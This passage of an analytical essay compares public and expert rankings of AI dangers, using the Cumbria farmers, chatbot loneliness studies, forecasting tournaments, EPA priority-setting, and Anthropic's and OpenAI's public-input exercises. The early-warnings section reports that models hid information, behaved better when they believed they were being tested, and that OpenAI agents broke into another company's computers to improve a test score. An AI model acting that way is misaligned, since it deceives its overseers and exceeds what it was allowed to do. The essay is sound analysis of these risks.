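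For *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne (1992) interviewed farmers in Cumbria about their dealings with scientists. In one experiment, scientists spread a caesium-binding mineral on hillside plots and fenced sheep in to graze there. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, then quietly gave up the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but hill farmers knew there wasn't enough of it.

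The farmers knew about sheep and grass, but they didn't discover the mistake about the soil. Some ecologists told Wynne they had known about it and had warned the government at the time. That failure was therefore more like the problem with instrumental convergence, where one group of specialists doesn't know what another has worked out.

The farmers also suspected the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site. Scientists said the mix of isotopes clearly showed that it came from Chernobyl. Officials later attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl and the rest to other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield. So the farmers were partly right, although much of their case was that the authorities had been secretive about the fire.

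The experts also got important things right. In 1989, inspectors checked more than 11,000 carcasses from the restricted areas and found none above the limit. Nisbet describes how farmers regained some trust by helping with the measurements and talking to scientists from a local institute, who were open about what they didn't know. An expert assessment of the radiation dose to people who eat lamb finally allowed the government to lift the restrictions. We also can't tell from one famous failure how often local people know better than scientists.

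### Emotional dependence on chatbots

People who use chatbots every day may know things about them that developers don't. In the American surveys, the public was much more concerned than the experts that AI would weaken connection between people. Among the experts, more women (45%) than men (35%) were highly concerned.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a survey by Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third (33%) said they had an AI companion, and those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least 26% must have had both an AI companion and a strong in-person friendship.

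The link between AI companions and loneliness does not show that companions make people lonely, because lonely people have more reason to want one. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones and 29% of the others use a companion. Then about 30% of users will be lonely, compared with 15% of non-users, even if companions have no effect on loneliness.

Lawsuits provide a different kind of evidence. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters. The company agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had had such thoughts for years and that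 ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The chat records in these cases can show that a chatbot responded dangerously to a vulnerable teenager, but not whether he would have lived without it. A settlement doesn't establish that either. Individual cases also can't show how common the harm is. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so at that rate roughly 70,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Chatbots could be raising or lowering this number, and either change would be hard to detect.

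OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users (about 1.2 million people) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Experiments are better at separating cause from correlation, and their results are mixed. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely soon afterwards, about as much as talking to another person. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to use it, so this result is again only a correlation.

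The most useful experiment is about ordinary chatbot use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socializing.

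Few participants used AI for company, and 84% used it most often for productivity. In their written answers, people described asking others for help with things they would otherwise have given to an AI. If you ask a chatbot how to fix a bicycle, you don't need to ask a neighbor, and you miss the conversation you would have had.

The evidence from this experiment is only moderately strong. If giving up AI had no effect, a difference in loneliness as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found would turn up about three times in 100. The participants knew which group they were in, and people willing to do without AI for two weeks may not be typical. The difference was also slightly larger two weeks after people went back to using AI, when one might expect it to shrink. They may have kept some of their new habits, or the increase may have been due to chance.

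This experiment supports the public's broad worry about human connection more than the specific fear that people will fall in love with chatbots. The experts in the 2024 survey did not have these results, so their lower concern was not unreasonable at the time. Experts have also long known about emotional attachment to chatbots, so if today's experts have a blind spot here, they are giving a known danger too little weight. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built a simple chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it, and spent much of his later career warning about such uses of computers.

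### How experts' forecasts have fared

A fairer test would score many predictions that experts made before anyone knew the outcomes. The nearest thing to this compares experts with superforecasters, people with no special training in the subject who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. (They are not typical members of the public either.)

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought AI experts and superforecasters together for a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other, though they had months to debate the question.

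Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

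One way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters scored 0.95. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups did far worse than if they had answered 50%.

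The two groups were about equally accurate across all the subjects in the tournament. People who did well on the short-term questions were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly. The record so far therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the gravest danger. It does suggest that AI experts have tended to underestimate AI, which is a little worrying because some of the dangers they rank highest depend on how capable it becomes.

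Experts' forecasts also depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right.

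### Warnings that came early

The best evidence in favor of safety researchers is what they wrote before anyone could observe the behaviors they described. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a system that behaves well while it is weak and people are watching it, then stops once it is strong enough. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues explained in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* how ordinary training could produce such a system.

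At the time, many people in machine learning considered what Omohundro described science fiction. Researchers have since caught models hiding information and behaving better when they believe they are being tested, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers to get a better test score. Breaking in as a step towards an ordinary goal is close to what Omohundro described.

The match is imperfect because the early writers worried most about systems that seek power over the long term, while the agents in the Hugging Face case mainly tried to get information about their test. Some of the deception also appeared in tests that researchers had designed to provoke it. The predictions themselves may have helped produce the behavior, since AI systems learn from internet text that includes a good deal of writing about deceptive AI.

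A fair count of experts' mistakes would also include false alarms. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. The fear was reasonable but years too early for that model, which OpenAI released in full that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Even so, the safety researchers worked out something important by reasoning alone. A poll of the public could not have replaced them, because people rarely worry about a kind of failure they have never seen or heard of.

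### Critics within the field

Some AI experts criticize how other experts think about risk. When Field asked about misconceptions, one participant wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another complained that people associate catastrophe with rogue AI and overlook slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organizations change than on what the systems can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, researchers who mostly test models may overestimate how soon a new ability will have effects outside the lab. They also argue that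 the most neglected defense is resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

This is a good argument about jobs, because a company has to reorganize its work before AI can replace many of its staff. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't have to wait for any institution to change, and a criminal with a capable model wouldn't have to either.

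Lazar and Nelson (2023) argue in *AI safety on whose terms?* that safety depends on the institutions that use a technology as well as on its design, so technical work alone can't ensure it. A perfectly obedient AI system could still do great harm if a government used it to spy on its citizens. They also argue that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count.

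Their criticism applies less to AI risk specialists in general than it once did, because Saeri and colleagues' panel ranked concentration of power near the top. The criticism still applies to AI companies' safety frameworks, which deal almost entirely with what the model itself can do.

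## How should rules for AI behavior use both rankings?

In environmental policy, the United States has already had to choose between a public ranking of dangers and an expert one. In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked 75 of its professional staff to compare 31 environmental problems. They looked separately at cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and other harms such as reduced visibility and damage to statues. They ranked indoor radon near the top, while the public worried more about chemical waste. According to the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk*, they concluded in *Unfinished Business* (1987) that EPA's priorities matched public opinion more closely than the staff's own estimates of risk.

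The staff did not think this was necessarily a mistake. Some problems may have ranked low because the agency was already spending money to control them. Similarly, a chatbot may rarely insult anyone because its developer has worked for years to prevent insults, and the problem could return if that work stopped.

Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked EPA's outside scientific advisers to review these findings. The EPA Science Advisory Board set up a committee of 39 experts from universities, state governments, industry and public interest groups. Its report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), came out when Americans were spending about $100 billion a year on environmental protection. *Reducing Risk* told the agency to concentrate on the problems where it could reduce risk the most, whereas *Unfinished Business* had ranked problems by the size of the risk. A very large risk that nobody knows how to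 reduce may deserve less money than a moderate one with a cheap remedy. The board also wanted the public to have a substantial voice in setting priorities, since the public lives with the risks.

Reilly (1990) released the report in a speech, *Aiming Before We Shoot*, and called for a national debate about it. EPA Journal (1991) discussed whether Congress and the agency should set priorities this way and whether the science was good enough.

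Spending changed much less than the discussion did. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, had already listed the obstacles: detailed legal requirements, political and public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data. EPA could not simply take money Congress had provided for waste sites and spend it on radon. In Maine, where an advisory committee made its own ranking, the state budget also stayed closer to public opinion than to the committee's judgment.

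An AI developer has more freedom than EPA had. No legislature divides up its safety budget, so it could move staff from one danger to another within weeks. It also doesn't answer to voters if it chooses badly.

### Following the experts or following the public

Suppose a developer has $5 million left in this year's safety budget, enough for one of two projects. Stricter limits on offensive output would prevent two million abusive replies. More testing for weapons uplift would halve the chance that the company's model gives decisive help with an attack that kills 100,000 people. The company's specialists put that chance at 1 in 10,000 this year, so the testing would save five lives on average. (All these figures are invented.)

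Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, made a well-known case for following experts in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. One of his examples was a lawsuit over whether to spend another $9.3 million cleaning a New Hampshire waste site that was already mostly clean. The money would have made the soil clean enough for children to eat a little of it on 245 days a year instead of 70, but no children played there because the site was a swamp.

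Breyer blamed a cycle in which public alarm leads Congress to write strict laws, and agencies then spend heavily to remove the last traces of a small risk. He proposed a small group of career officials with experience in several agencies and in Congress. They would be insulated from politics and have the authority to shift resources to uses that would save more lives.

Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common top concern among Saeri and colleagues' panelists, so a similar group inside an AI company would probably pay for the weapons testing. The best argument for letting such a group decide is that users see abusive replies and complain about them, but nobody complains about a weapons test that the company didn't run. A developer that responds mainly to complaints will therefore spend too little on testing.

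The main objection is that the experts would be making moral choices on everyone else's behalf, and insulating them from politics would make those choices harder to correct. Breyer's officials would also have had better evidence than AI experts do. Toxicologists disagree about how many cancers a chemical causes, but they have animal tests and medical records, while nobody has a comparable record of attacks carried out with AI.

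Following the public's ranking avoids leaving the decision to unelected experts. People who might die in an attack never agreed to that risk, so it is reasonable for them to have a say in which dangers a company tackles first. But people cannot rank failures they have never heard of, and a pollster can change the order of their concerns by changing the list of dangers in the survey.

The polls give little support to the popular account that a developer following the public would choose the limits on offensive output. In YouGov's spring survey, harmful weapons ranked above societal biases, the closest item to offensive speech. Deepfakes ranked first, so a developer that took the survey literally would work on those instead of funding either project. But if "offensive output" includes sexualized images of real people, stricter limits would count as work on deepfakes, and the public might well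 choose them.

### Dividing the work or combining the lists

Another possibility is to have experts estimate what each project would achieve and have the public judge how bad each outcome would be, since that is the job each group is best placed to do.

In the example, the public would have to compare five deaths with two million abusive replies. Testing is the better choice if one death is worse than 400,000 abusive replies, and most people would presumably say that it is. But if the true chance of an attack were 1 in a million, testing would save an average of one life every 20 years, and it would be the better choice only if one death were worse than 40 million abusive replies. Many people would still choose testing, but the choice would be less obvious, especially if some of the abuse reached vulnerable teenagers.

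The result therefore depends heavily on the experts' estimates, which differ enormously for AI catastrophes. A deeper objection is that facts and values are hard to separate. Whoever prepares the figures has to decide which replies count as abusive and whether to show the public an average or a worst case, and can influence the answer without meaning to.

A developer could instead treat a danger as a priority if either group ranks it high. This makes sense if the two groups tend to overlook different dangers. Suppose there are 20 dangers, five of them serious, and each group spots 80% of the serious ones and wrongly worries about 20% of the others. Each group alone would list seven dangers, including four of the serious ones. If the groups make their mistakes independently, the combined list would have about ten dangers and would usually include all five serious ones.

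Acting on the combined list costs more because about half of it is false alarms. The benefit would also be smaller in practice, since both groups read the same news and probably miss some of the same things. The main objection is that a longer list doesn't help anyone divide a fixed budget. In the example, weapons testing would get the money because experts rank weapons high and neither group puts offensive speech near the top. But if the choice were between weapons testing and preventing sexualized deepfakes, both would be on the list, and the developer would need some other way to decide.

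Combining the lists is more useful for deciding what to investigate, where missing a danger is worse than looking into a false alarm. Dividing the work between facts and values is better for deciding how to spend the money. The developer should also ask, as EPA's advisers did, what the extra money would achieve. If the developer has already run ten thorough weapons tests, an eleventh may find very little. It could then be better to spend the $5 million on abusive replies, even though everyone agrees that a weapon would do more harm.

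### Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic was training its model Claude with a "constitution", a list of principles chosen by its staff. Claude used these principles to judge and revise its own answers. For an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write another list. The two organizations recruited participants to resemble the US adult population in age, gender, income and region.

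Participants used Polis, an online system where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 votes each. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a public constitution and left out those that divided people, such as ones about whether an AI system should put the common good ahead of individual liberty.

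About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on balanced, objective answers and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe what a model should do, whereas Anthropic's more often described what a model should avoid.

The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. Using the public's principles therefore seems not to have made the model much less capable, at least at this small size and on these tests.

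Anthropic kept its own constitution but added a principle from the experiment, on respecting disability rights, to the version for Claude 3, which it released in 2024. It decided separately when a model's dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, in a policy it published a month before the results of the experiment. The public's principles would have been too general for that purpose. Nearly everyone can support a principle against helping people do harm, but a developer would still have to decide which biology questions a model should refuse.

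### What people asked OpenAI to change

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

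OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. If the researchers counted agreement on pairs of answers, as seems likely, random guessing would have agreed 50% of the time. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views, because the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, and it could have relied partly on those instead of the Spec.

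Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes how OpenAI responded to participants' views. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, and the Spec it published that October includes this wording (OpenAI, 2025). It turned down a request for more freedom to tailor political content to particular people, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed for more research and product development.

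People can want different things as users and as citizens, so OpenAI may not be overruling the public when it refuses to allow tailored political content. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter that will win over her brother-in-law sees a useful service, but she may see manipulation if a campaign orders ten million such letters. Political propaganda ranked third among Americans' concerns in YouGov's survey, so the refusal may fit the public's fears better than the answers people gave in OpenAI's survey do. This is uncertain because the two surveys covered different people. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged each case alone, for example by considering erotica without having to think about children's safety.

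Asking people for reasons as well as preferences can help with this. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that pairs contested prompts with criteria for a good answer, so that others can see why a group preferred one answer to another. The criteria would show, for instance, whether people who liked a tailored letter had considered what would happen if everyone could order one.

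### The limits OpenAI sets itself

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people choose for themselves, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI is asking the public where it disagrees with the balance.

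Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found the "red lines" unchanged. These are OpenAI's commitments never to let people use its models for the gravest harms, including terrorism, child abuse, mass surveillance, and the creation of biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. The hierarchy of rules is also much the same. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI assigned these levels:

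| Behavior | Who can relax the rule |
|---|---|
| Hateful content about protected groups | No user or developer |
| Political manipulation aimed at particular people or groups | No user or developer |
| Erotica and extreme gore | Only OpenAI, for example for a particular product |
| Gratuitous insults | Users and developers, by asking |
| Swearing | Users and developers, even by implication |

"Offensive speech" therefore covers several rules, some much stricter than others. A balding professor can ask for jokes about his hair, but no user can ask for slurs. OpenAI bans slurs as firmly as it bans help with a bioweapon, so it did not need to decide which was worse when it wrote those rules. Adding another prohibition to a document takes little work, but the company has to rank dangers when it decides which rules to pay people to test, and the public has no part in that decision.

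OpenAI also changed some rules on autonomous action. Mowshowitz describes a new section that requires models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. Under another rule, which users cannot override, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise. This rule would have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, though it is not clear that the break-in prompted it.

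At the same time, OpenAI lowered the status of its general rule on controlling side effects, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz regrets this but notes that it may make no practical difference, given what users could already authorize. The public might have had views on the change, since keeping AI under human control was one of its top two priorities in the AP-NORC poll, but there is no sign that OpenAI surveyed people about the change. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so even the Spec's fixed limits are partly goals.

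### Should the public have a say on catastrophic misuse?

The known changes from these two exercises concern disability and political content. Neither appears to have changed a rule on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

OpenAI's survey was unlikely to produce such a change. The researchers chose prompts where the best behavior seemed to be a matter of opinion, and the company said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the hierarchy. The lack of public influence on the weapons rules is mostly the result of people not being asked about them, so it doesn't show that people are content with those rules.

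OpenAI has good reasons not to put the ban itself to a vote. Almost everyone would presumably support it, so OpenAI would learn little from the result. A ban on helping terrorists also shouldn't depend on current public opinion. The public can't review the most detailed tests because publishing them could help an attacker.

But a ban leaves open how much inconvenience and risk to accept in enforcing it. Suppose people send a model a million legitimate biology questions a day, along with ten from would-be attackers. A moderate filter stops nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate questions, or 10,000. A strict filter stops 9.9 on average and wrongly blocks 5%, or 50,000. Moving to the strict filter means blocking about 44,000 more students, doctors and researchers for each additional attacker it stops. (These numbers are invented too.)

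Microbiologists can estimate how much a chatbot's answer would help an attacker, but their training does not prepare them to judge how many students a company should turn away to keep that answer from an attacker, or how long it should delay a release to run more tests. The company is poorly placed to decide either question alone, because it loses money when it blocks customers or releases a model late, while an attack could kill people who have never used a chatbot.

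Polls show that most people also worry about misuse. It would be odd to consult the public about erotica and political speeches because people care about those topics, but leave the public out of decisions about misuse.

OpenAI could ask a representative group to choose between filters without showing them anything dangerous, because people can weigh the tradeoff without knowing the technical details. The group might not choose the strict filter. Some people would accept a little more risk so that medical researchers don't lose a useful tool, and a company that assumed the public always wants more caution would misjudge them.

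Nobody knows the real numbers, but experts could give a low and a high estimate of the danger, and participants could say which filter they would want in each case. If they chose the same filter both times, the developer could act on their answer without waiting for the experts to agree.
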